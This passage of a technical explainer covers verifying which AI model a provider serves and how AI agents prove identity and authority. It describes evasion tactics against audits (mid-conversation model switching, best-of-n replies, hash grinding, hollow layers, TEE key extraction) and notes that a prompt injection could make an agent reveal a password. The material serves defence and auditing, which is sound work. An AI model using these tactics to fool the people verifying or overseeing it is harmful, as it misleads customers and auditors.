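A reseller can also give a customer the genuine model for the first few turns of a conversation and then switch to a cheap one. This is profitable because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

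Switching models mid-conversation also makes the substitute harder to detect, because a model that continues another model's conversation picks up its style. A classifier recognised 87% of Claude Haiku 5.5's replies as not being Claude Sonnet 5.5's when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but 54% when Haiku took over from Sonnet after four turns. For DeepSeek taking over from Sonnet, the figure fell from 97% to 72%. Adding such conversations to the classifier's training data raised the DeepSeek figure to 83%, but helped little with Haiku and not at all with MiniMax M3, which the classifier had not been trained on.

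To find out what the substitutes were imitating, Tian rewrote the earlier turns while keeping the user's next message the same. Having another model paraphrase these turns removed much of the effect. Rewriting them in a third model's style made the substitute's replies look more like that third model's. The substitutes were therefore imitating style, and they copied very little text directly. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared earlier in the conversation.

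Requests for random numbers still caught every substitute after a switch, but long conversations also changed the genuine models' answers. Gemma 3 27B gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in a new conversation, but gave 7 in a long one 77% of the time. An auditor with reference answers from new conversations would have flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them. With references of that kind, MET rejected each of the nine genuine models at least 55% of the time.

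### Ranking a reply among genuine ones

Both problems arise because a reply depends on the conversation so far, while the auditor's reference answers come from other conversations. Tian's solution, LINEUP, gets the references from the same conversation. At each turn to be checked, the auditor sends the entire history to the developer's official API m times. The history includes whatever the reseller's model has already written. A scoring function, such as a trained classifier, rates how much each reply resembles the claimed model's writing. The reseller's reply then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

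u = (number of genuine replies with a lower score + V) / (m + 1)

V is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads the ranks evenly over the range and breaks ties between scores. A low u means that the reply looks less typical of the claimed model than that model's own replies do.

If the reseller is honest, all m + 1 replies come from the same model with the same history, so the reseller's reply is equally likely to take any place in the order, and u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any scoring function, so a poor one makes the test miss substitutes but doesn't make it flag more honest resellers. RUT relies on the same reasoning, but LINEUP doesn't need the model's weights because the genuine replies can come from an API.

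One turn is not enough. With four genuine replies, even a substitute that always comes last gets a u anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and u is below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. LINEUP therefore combines k turns with a statistic that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1925:

F = −2 · (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₖ)

For an honest reseller, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Suppose the auditor checks four turns and gets u = 0.1 each time. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.303, so F = 8 × 2.303 = 18.4. The 5% threshold for eight degrees of freedom is 15.5, so the auditor rejects the claim. An honest reseller would produce an F of at least 18.4 less than 2% of the time. A single turn with u = 0.1 gives F = 4.6, which is below the threshold of 6.0 for two degrees of freedom.

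Tian fixed the hypotheses in advance, then tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. With four genuine replies at each of four turns, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute model. The detection rate depended heavily on the pair of models.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Sessions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% |
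| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 93% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 57% |

An honest reseller would fail about one session in 18, so an auditor should check several sessions before accusing a reseller. Each audit took 16 calls to the official API, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. The reseller can't recognise the audit, because the auditor checks turns of ordinary conversation and sends the extra calls to the official API.

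A simpler test, a fixed threshold on the classifier's score, caught 77% of substitutes over four turns, compared with 82% for LINEUP in the same analysis. The simpler test requires a recent set of honest conversations with the same settings, which auditors rarely have and LINEUP doesn't need. Replacing the rank with an MMD calculated from the classifier's internal representation of each reply raised detection to 100%, with 5% of honest sessions rejected.

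A reseller that knows the scoring function can try to evade detection by generating several replies with the cheap model and sending the one that scores best. In tests on open-weight models, choosing the best of eight reduced detection from 90% to 78%, but it multiplied the cost of the cheap model's output by eight and didn't work against the MMD version. Using the cheap model for only a random quarter of the replies was more effective, and LINEUP detected about 35% of those sessions after eight turns.

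LINEUP doesn't solve the problem of quantisation either. With a classifier as the scoring function, it rejected models with 8-bit weights about as often as expected by chance. Scoring replies by their probability under the claimed model makes the test more sensitive to how the model is run, but requires access to that model's weights. With this score, LINEUP rejected the model every time the temperature changed.

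The auditor should also collect the genuine replies at the same time as the reseller's, with the same settings. In an earlier run, Tian collected the genuine replies two to four days after the reseller's, and LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. The delay may have caused these rejections, since developers change their services, but the model's reasoning settings also differed in that run.

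The main practical obstacle is that LINEUP requires access to the genuine model. A company that uses a reseller to save money can open an official account and check a sample of its conversations. But many shadow API customers use a reseller because the developer won't sell to them. They would need an auditor in another country to run the test, and the auditor would have to read their conversations and send them to the developer.

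## Cryptographic and hardware proof of which model ran

A provider can offer stronger evidence of which model it ran than the model's answers alone. It can let someone who holds the weights repeat the computation, attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, or run the model on a processor that reports which software it has loaded.

### Why honest machines disagree

A verifier can try to check which model ran by running the same prompt through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results. But two machines running the same model often give different answers, because computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits and round after every step.

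Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up thousands of products to get each intermediate value, and the order depends on the processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests can also affect which sub-networks process a token.

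The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same model and software and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its most likely token.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order gives reproducible results on fixed hardware, but providers use many kinds of processor. Such software can also be slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites one library that slows a single GPU by 58% to 98%. Most verifiers therefore accept small differences in results and have to set a limit on their size.

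### Checking activations and tokens

A verifier can feed the prompt and the finished answer into the model as one sequence and get the predictions for every position in a single pass, without generating the answer again. This typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation.

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, compares activations. The provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, along with their positions, and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the values and checks that they are close enough to the provider's. TOPLOC uses the same tolerance for every model, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it fails to detect minor changes such as quantisation.

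Activations also can't show that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, run the genuine model over it once, and send the resulting activations, which would match perfectly.

Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

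zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number calculated from a seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so only rounding can make an honest provider choose a different token. The verifier measures each disagreement by how far the provider's token falls short:

d = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

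Suppose the verifier's totals are 14.20 for "due", 14.19 for "paid" and 9.70 for "overdue". If the provider sent "paid", d is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but if it sent "overdue", d is 4.5, which is too large for rounding to explain. The verifier averages d over many tokens, capping very large values so that one unusual token doesn't dominate the average.

To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the model on trusted machines of every kind the provider may use. It then picks a threshold that honest batches rarely exceed, for example 1% of the time. More than 98% of tokens match exactly between honest machines. In tests, the method distinguished a 4-bit quantised model from the full model with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens.

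Allowing more kinds of hardware makes small changes harder to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all four changes plotted, including a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest results from two types of GPU varied so much that the temperature change was hard to detect.

The other method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, but like TOPLOC it doesn't check what generated the text.

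The invoice company could use Token-DiFR today if it buys access to an open-weight model. Temperature 0 works well for tasks like reading invoices, and at that setting the random numbers drop out of the formula, so the company doesn't need the provider's seed. It would need a machine that can run the model, but only for the sample of answers it checks. Customers of Claude or GPT can't do this because they don't have the weights.

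### Committing to the weights

A provider with secret weights can start by publishing a commitment to them, as an owner can with secret watermark queries. A hash of the weight file can serve as the commitment, but checking even one weight against it requires the whole file.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The provider splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a block belongs to the committed weights, the provider reveals the block and one neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier uses these to recalculate the root and checks that it matches the committed one. For a million blocks, the provider reveals about 20 hashes. The provider can't substitute a different block without finding two inputs with the same hash.

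This still reveals the block. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here, the statement is that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt.

### Proving a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and checking a multiplication takes much less work than doing it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses such a check.

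Suppose the input matrix X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random number z and turns each side into a single number:

from Y: 19 + 22z + 43z² + 50z³

from X and W: (1 + 3z²)(5 + 6z) + (2 + 4z²)(7 + 8z)

At z = 10, both lines equal 54,539. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50 for the last entry, the first line would give 55,539. A false Y can match for at most three values of z, because the difference between the two lines is a cubic with at most three roots. Real systems choose z from a very large range, more than 10³⁷ values in one recent design, so a false product has almost no chance of passing. For n-by-n matrices, this check takes roughly n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing the product in the ordinary way.

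The provider must not know z before it has committed to Y, or it could invent a Y that passes the check. Most systems calculate z by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far, so the provider can produce the proof without exchanging messages with the verifier. The verifier never sees X, W or Y, only commitments to them and short proofs of the sums' values at z. Random masking keeps these proofs from revealing the entries of X, W or Y.

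For steps that aren't multiplications, such as converting scores to probabilities, the usual solution is a public table of inputs and outputs, with a proof that every pair used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries and proves each layer separately. The commitment to one layer's output is also the commitment to the next layer's input, so the provider can't change the values between layers.

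Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system of the same name that uses the prime 2,130,706,433. A result that was wrong by exactly that amount would look correct, so Sable includes limits that keep every value too small to wrap.

### The cost of a full proof

zkLLM, published in 2024, was the first system to prove the computation of a multi-billion-parameter language model. Karvonen and colleagues report that, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. Assuming a separate proof for every token, they estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, and they call such methods impractical. A prover, like a verifier, can instead process the finished answer in one pass.

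Measurements of zkLLM vary widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with a proof of 183 kB. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a model of the same size, excluding one-off setup. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced proving time for small models, and according to Song it proves GPT-2 inference in 21.8 seconds.

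Two systems from late 2026, Sable and FlashProve, can produce proofs for much larger models. Sable comes from the company MoonMath.ai, and Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The FlashProve figures below are Anthropic's, as given in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

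| System | Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Proof size | Compared with ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 2,048 | 47.8 s | Not given | 249 times |
| DeepProve | 270 million parameters | 1,024 | 1,278 s | 18.13 MB | Not measured |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 41 to 50 times |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 1,024 | About 9 s | 18.78 MB | 72 to 94 times |

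The last column uses a different baseline for each system, so it can't be used to rank them. For example, Sable's baseline is its own serving engine, while FlashProve's is vLLM, a widely used program, on eight GPUs. FlashProve's nine seconds is an average calculated from its speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. Solberg notes that it reaches this speed in batches of 24 requests, and a full batch would take nearly four minutes. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

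According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. That is more than 5,000 times as long as the new system takes.

An ordinary computer can check a proof. This takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread for FlashProve and 19 seconds for Sable. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A company could afford that for a decision about a large payment, but not for every message to a chatbot.

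### What these proofs leave out

FlashProve and Sable prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, because exact proofs don't work with the rounding of ordinary inference. FlashProve's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text, and Sable's differed at 13.7%. At 6.8% per token, if the differences were independent, only about one 100-token answer in 1,100 would contain none. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version and can't prove the ordinary model's answers afterwards. The loss of quality may be small, since Sable's scores on two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics.

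By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if someone cuts an answer short, the remaining part still passes as a shorter answer. It can handle at most 1,024 tokens, which would be too few for many invoices with their instructions.

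Sable's proofs cover the whole answer, up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But they are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models and auditors.

Errors in the software are another risk. FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove its protocol secure and its slow verifier correct. The fast verifier agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but FlashProve doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Infobae also reports a warning that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

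### Proving only a sample

A provider can save work by committing to all of a computation's intermediate values and then proving only a random sample of the steps. If a fraction σ of the steps are false, k random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Ten checks have a 99.9% chance of catching a provider that falsified half the steps, but only a 65% chance if it falsified a tenth. The method works well against a provider that swaps the whole model, since nearly every step is then wrong, but poorly against one that alters a few steps.

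The provider must not be able to influence the sample. If a hash of the commitment determines which steps to prove, the provider can change an irrelevant detail, get a new hash, and repeat until the hash selects only steps it computed honestly. Song says a provider could do this in 12.5 milliseconds with one published system, which therefore needs random numbers from an outside source.

Song proposed FlashProve-Next in a single-author preprint from November 2026. Despite the name, it does not come from the FlashProve team. To withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts, it draws 105 checks from each of three pools. If half the work in a pool is false, one attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and the probability that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is at most 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. To give similar protection when only a tenth of the work is false, it would need 2,073 checks in total instead of 315,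 and 6.6 times as much proving work.

The design's main advantage is that it works with ordinary floating-point inference. Each check recalculates a single step from the provider's recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer, and the tolerance can be narrow. In tests on five models, the system wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks. It did reject answers from a server running a 4-bit version of the model.

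Song states that, by default, the design's guarantee covers only providers that falsify at least half of the computation or the tokens. Song also describes how a provider might save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt by blanking out the earlier text partway through the network, while the system would count only about 4% as false. With texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider could skip 19% to 37% of the computation without exceeding the rounding tolerance.

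The fastest version also lacks a complete proof that it is zero-knowledge, and nobody has formally verified that the code matches the machine-checked mathematics. Song has run this version with a full set of checks only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Proving one answer took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as producing it. For a model with 4 billion parameters, Song used six checks. These are one researcher's tests of their own system.

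Other designs need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the network's values in 5.8 milliseconds and opens those along one path. But this reveals the weights on that path, and the protocol relies on an assumption about how differently other models behave. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking selected layers of Llama 2 adds less than 1% to the provider's time. The chance of catching a false answer depends on which layers the verifier selects.

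A provider can also prove only a random sample of its answers. If a proof takes 72 times as much computing as the answer, proving 1% of answers adds 72% to the provider's computing. This deters a provider that routinely substitutes models. One that cheats on 1% of requests would have about a 63% chance of being caught in 10,000 requests, if it had to commit to every answer before the auditor chose which ones to check.

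### A valid proof from a hollow model

Even a perfect proof over secret weights doesn't show that the provider ran a large model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can fill a large architecture with weights that do almost nothing.

A transformer layer adds a correction to its input. In simplified form,

output = x + h(x) · W

where h(x) is the result of the layer's internal calculations and W is its last weight matrix. If every entry of W is zero, the output equals x and the layer has no effect. A provider could take a model with 32 layers, insert 32 empty ones, and advertise a 64-layer model. It commits to all 64 layers but skips the empty ones when it serves customers. The answers are the same either way, so it can produce a valid proof for the 64-layer model. Gong and colleagues also describe a way to make a model look wider by adding dimensions that carry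 no new information.

Each proof still takes as much computation as the large architecture requires. A provider using this attack therefore saves the most computation when it proves only the few answers that an auditor selects.

The commitment hides the weights, so nobody can see the empty layers. Public weights remove this problem because anyone can inspect the published model, calculate the commitment from its file, and check that the provider used the same commitment. Gong and colleagues exclude public weights from their attack for this reason.

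The attack lets a provider lie about a model's size, but not switch models after committing. If a safety institute tests a hollow model and publishes the results with the commitment, customers can confirm they are using the model the institute tested. A customer with no access to the weights should therefore rely on test results tied to a commitment and put little trust in the advertised parameter count.

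### Attestation by a processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps out other software, including the operating system and the server operator's programs. It can also attest to the code inside by signing a report with a key certified by the manufacturer. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia added a similar mode to its H100 GPUs, which sign their own reports and exchange encrypted data with the protected virtual machine.

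Suppose the invoice company wants to check a provider that uses a TEE. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement. The software creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE. The company's program sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key.

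The company's program checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the key, and that the random number is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report. It also compares the measurement with the one it expects, ideally calculated from published source code that outsiders have examined. If everything matches, it encrypts the invoice with the public key so only the attested software can read it.

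The measurement usually covers the program but not the weights it loads later, so the measurement alone would tell the company which program was running but not which model. To identify the model too, the measured program has to contain the expected hash of the weights, calculate the actual hash, and exit if they differ.

TEEs add far less overhead than cryptographic proofs. Song reports that Cai and colleagues measured a 2.9% throughput loss on an H100 handling 64 requests at once, and a 15.4% loss with one request at a time. The model runs in its ordinary form, with only the usual limits on text length.

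Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite, and it lets researchers inspect the software. A customer's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software is in the log can read it. Apple built the service mainly to keep customers' data private. Customers have to trust Apple both to make the processors and to run the servers.

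### Physical attacks on the memory

Attestation is only as secure as the key that signs the report. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small device, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the encrypted data passing to older DDR4 memory. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used the repetitions to work out an attestation key for SGX, an earlier Intel TEE. The equipment cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software, even software running outside a TEE.

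Battering RAM, led by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost about $50. The device behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. It gave the researchers access to data protected by SGX and let them defeat attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

TEE.fail extended the WireTap approach to the DDR5 memory in current servers. The team extracted attestation keys from machines using Intel's TDX and also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP. They then used forged reports to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, so an AI program could appear protected when it was not.

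The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its main software. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent such physical attacks. That position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries about other tenants, but it is much less reassuring here because the provider that might substitute a model often owns the server and can open it. One stolen key could support false reports until the manufacturer discovered the theft and revoked the key. An attestation is more convincing if an independent company houses the machine and controls who can touch it.

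### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Extra cost | Who sees the weights | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation (Token-DiFR) | One pass through the model for each answer checked | The verifier | The verifier, and its choice of tolerance |
| Full zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | Only the provider | The cryptography and the software, and the provider's account of what it committed to |
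| Sampled proof (FlashProve-Next) | About 103 times the time to answer, for a very small model | Only the provider, by design | The same, and that any cheating is large enough to catch |
| TEE | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput on an H100 | Only the provider, unless someone breaks into the TEE | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the server |

For an open-weight model, recomputation is the best choice for most customers. It costs the provider nothing, works with ordinary inference, and doesn't depend on a hardware maker. A small firm that can't run the model could pay an auditor to check a sample, although the auditor would have to read the firm's inputs, such as invoices.

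For a closed model, a TEE is the only one of these methods with low enough overhead to cover every answer, but physical attacks make it weakest against the provider itself. A provider could attest every answer with a TEE and also produce zero-knowledge proofs for a small random sample. A stolen attestation key would not help it forge those proofs. The provider would have to serve a version of the model that the proof system can handle, and FlashProve currently handles only short texts and deterministic answers.

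## Identity and credentials for AI agents

Suppose an employee of the invoice company asks an AI agent to book a flight for less than $600. Even with proof of which model the agent runs, the airline wouldn't know who operates the agent, which of its many conversations the request came from, whom it is acting for, or how much it may spend. To show these things, the agent needs credentials, which are data that the airline can check and that come from someone it trusts.

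### Lending the agent a password

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the employee's password. The airline then can't distinguish the agent from the employee, so it can't set a lower spending limit for the agent, and its log attributes every purchase to the employee. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the result as a black hole for accountability. The employee can't cut off the agent without changing the password everywhere else they use it. The password may also be in the model's context, where a prompt injection could get the model to reveal it.

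An agent that controls a web browser causes much the same problem even without the employee's password, because it clicks buttons in a session where the employee has already logged in. Another common shortcut is to give the agent a permanent API key with broad permissions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that both shortcuts destroy the accountability that made proper delegation valuable.

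### Booking a flight with limited tokens

OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012, lets a user give one service limited access to their account at another without handing over the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. An AI agent can get limited access to a user's account through the same procedure.

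The agent's program sends the employee's browser to the airline's authorisation server, which issues credentials. The employee logs in there, so the agent never receives the password. The server lists the permissions the agent is requesting, and the employee approves them. The server then sends the agent's program a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token. The program also sends the hash of a random secret at the start and sends the secret itself only when it exchanges the code, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.

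The access token is often a short statement signed by the server. In this case it could name the employee as the subject, the booking agent as the actor, and the airline's booking service as the only place that should accept it. It could permit the agent to search for flights and buy one ticket for up to $600, and it could expire after 15 minutes. Because the token names both the employee and the agent, the airline can enforce limits specific to the agent and record which of them made a purchase.

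The spending limit works only if the airline enforces it. A basic OAuth permission, called a scope, is a label such as "buy tickets", so the airline has to define a permission that includes an amount and check each purchase against that amount.

Suppose the booking agent asks another agent to choose a seat. If it passed on its own token, the seat agent could buy tickets too. With OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, the booking agent instead exchanges its token at the authorisation server for one that only permits choosing a seat on this booking. The new token keeps the employee as the subject and lists the seat agent as the current actor and the booking agent as the previous one.

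| Step | Credential | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Employee logs in | Password, sent only to the authorisation server | Account and time |
| Employee approves the booking agent | One-time code, then an access token | Who granted what, to which agent, and until when |
| Booking agent buys the ticket | Access token | Purchase, employee and agent |
| Booking agent calls the seat agent | Narrower token | The exchange and both agents |
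| Seat agent chooses a seat | Narrower token | Seat, employee and both agents |

The employee can later withdraw the booking agent's access and keep the same password.

### Delegation between organisations

The flight example is fairly easy because one authorisation server issues both tokens. South finds that existing standards work well inside a single organisation but have serious gaps when agents from different organisations delegate to each other. A service at the end of such a chain has to verify every step back to the user, and according to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed token format lets it do this. An exchanged token can list the earlier agents, but the server writes this list and the agents don't each sign it.

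Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, allow an agent to narrow its own token without contacting a server. The service that will accept the token has a secret key, k, and uses a keyed hash function, H:

t₀ = H(k, token number)

t₁ = H(t₀, "at most $600")

t₂ = H(t₁, "seat choice only")

The booking agent receives t₁ with its condition, adds "seat choice only", and passes t₂ with both conditions to the seat agent. The seat agent can't remove the last condition, because it would need t₁, which can't feasibly be calculated from t₂. The service knows k, so it can recalculate the whole chain and then check each condition.

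This makes access harder to withdraw. If the employee cancels the booking agent's access, the seat agent may still have a token that the authorisation server has never seen. That token will keep working until it expires, unless the service checks a list of cancelled tokens before every action. South calls revocation largely unsolved in such systems and suggests limiting how many times a token can be used. An expiry time alone offers little protection, since an agent can take many actions in 15 minutes.

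### Stolen tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. The tokens connected Drift to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used them to export data from those accounts without a password. Google's threat intelligence team said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

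Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. This cut off the attackers without locking the customers' own staff out of Salesforce, but most of the copying had already happened.

A service can instead issue a token tied to the agent's private key and require the agent to sign each request with that key. Someone who copies only the token then can't use it. FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for banking and other high-risk uses, requires this. Signing requests might not have protected Drift's customers, though, because attackers inside Drift's systems could also have used or stolen the keys.

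### Signed web requests

Many websites the agent visits have no account for the employee and issue no token. Their operators may still want to know whose program is visiting, since many of them block bots. Programs usually identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. Websites also check IP addresses, but customers of cloud services often share or change them.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed protocol in which an agent signs its requests with its operator's key. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the procedure. The operator publishes its public keys at a web address. For each request, the agent signs the name of the website it is visiting, the address of the keys, and the signature's start and expiry times. The website fetches the keys and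 checks the signature. It can then recognise the same operator on later visits, even if the operator has changed its keys or IP address.

The signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. As Meunier and Major point out, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the signature covers just the website's name and the address of the keys, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. If the agent also signs the page address, the type of request and a hash of the content, a copied signature works only for an identical request.

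An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the published list, but websites will accept it until they refresh their saved copies. In the draft's example, a website may keep its copy for a day. The protocol has no faster way to cancel a key.

The protocol does not cover delegation. Meunier and Major describe a case in which an agent uses a remote browser and both sign the request. The browser's signature shows that it forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised it to act. An airline would therefore also need an OAuth token before selling the employee a ticket.

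### Signed descriptions of agents and tools

An agent needs information about what another agent can do before giving it a task. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) provides this in an agent card, a file that lists an agent's name, operator, skills and accepted login methods. Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, operators have been able to sign their cards. As with a signed model file, the signature proves who signed the card but not that its contents are true. According to South, A2A also leaves many questions about authorisation open, including how to restrict what agents further along a chain may do. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a similar file for Web Bot Auth that lists the agent's purpose, expected request rate and keys.

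Agents usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose original design had no authentication. In 2025, somebody published postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. The tool copied a project by Postmark, an email delivery company, and let agents send email through Postmark's service. Koi Security found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released that September, secretly sent the publisher a copy of every email. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

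A narrower token would not have helped, because the package could not work without permission to send email. A signature from Postmark would have exposed the copy only to users who knew that Postmark signed its packages and who checked for the signature.

### Proposals for agent identity

The main proposals differ in what they identify. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, roughly one chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for instance if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as safety documents, past incidents, and links to the IDs of any agents the instance created.

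In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it creates more agents at several companies to make the calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could instead trace IP addresses, so IDs might only save time here. The scammer could also choose companies that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company requires one.

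An ID doesn't show what an agent may do, so South and colleagues combine three tokens: one for the user's identity, one for the agent's, and a delegation token that states the permissions. The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and the user signs it, so nobody can attach the permissions to a different agent. In ordinary OAuth, the authorisation server signs the token, and a service has to trust the server's record of what the user approved.

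The OpenID Foundation's paper emphasizes the consistent use of existing standards more. South warns that if every vendor builds its own system, an agent could need dozens of identities. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending the existing login standard to describe an agent and its chain of delegation.

NIST has so far planned a narrower project. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration of how companies could apply existing standards to their own agents. The initial project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help the airline decide whether to trust an unfamiliar agent. The February paper consists mostly of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It received more than 600 formal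 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a 10 November talk on NIST's next steps.

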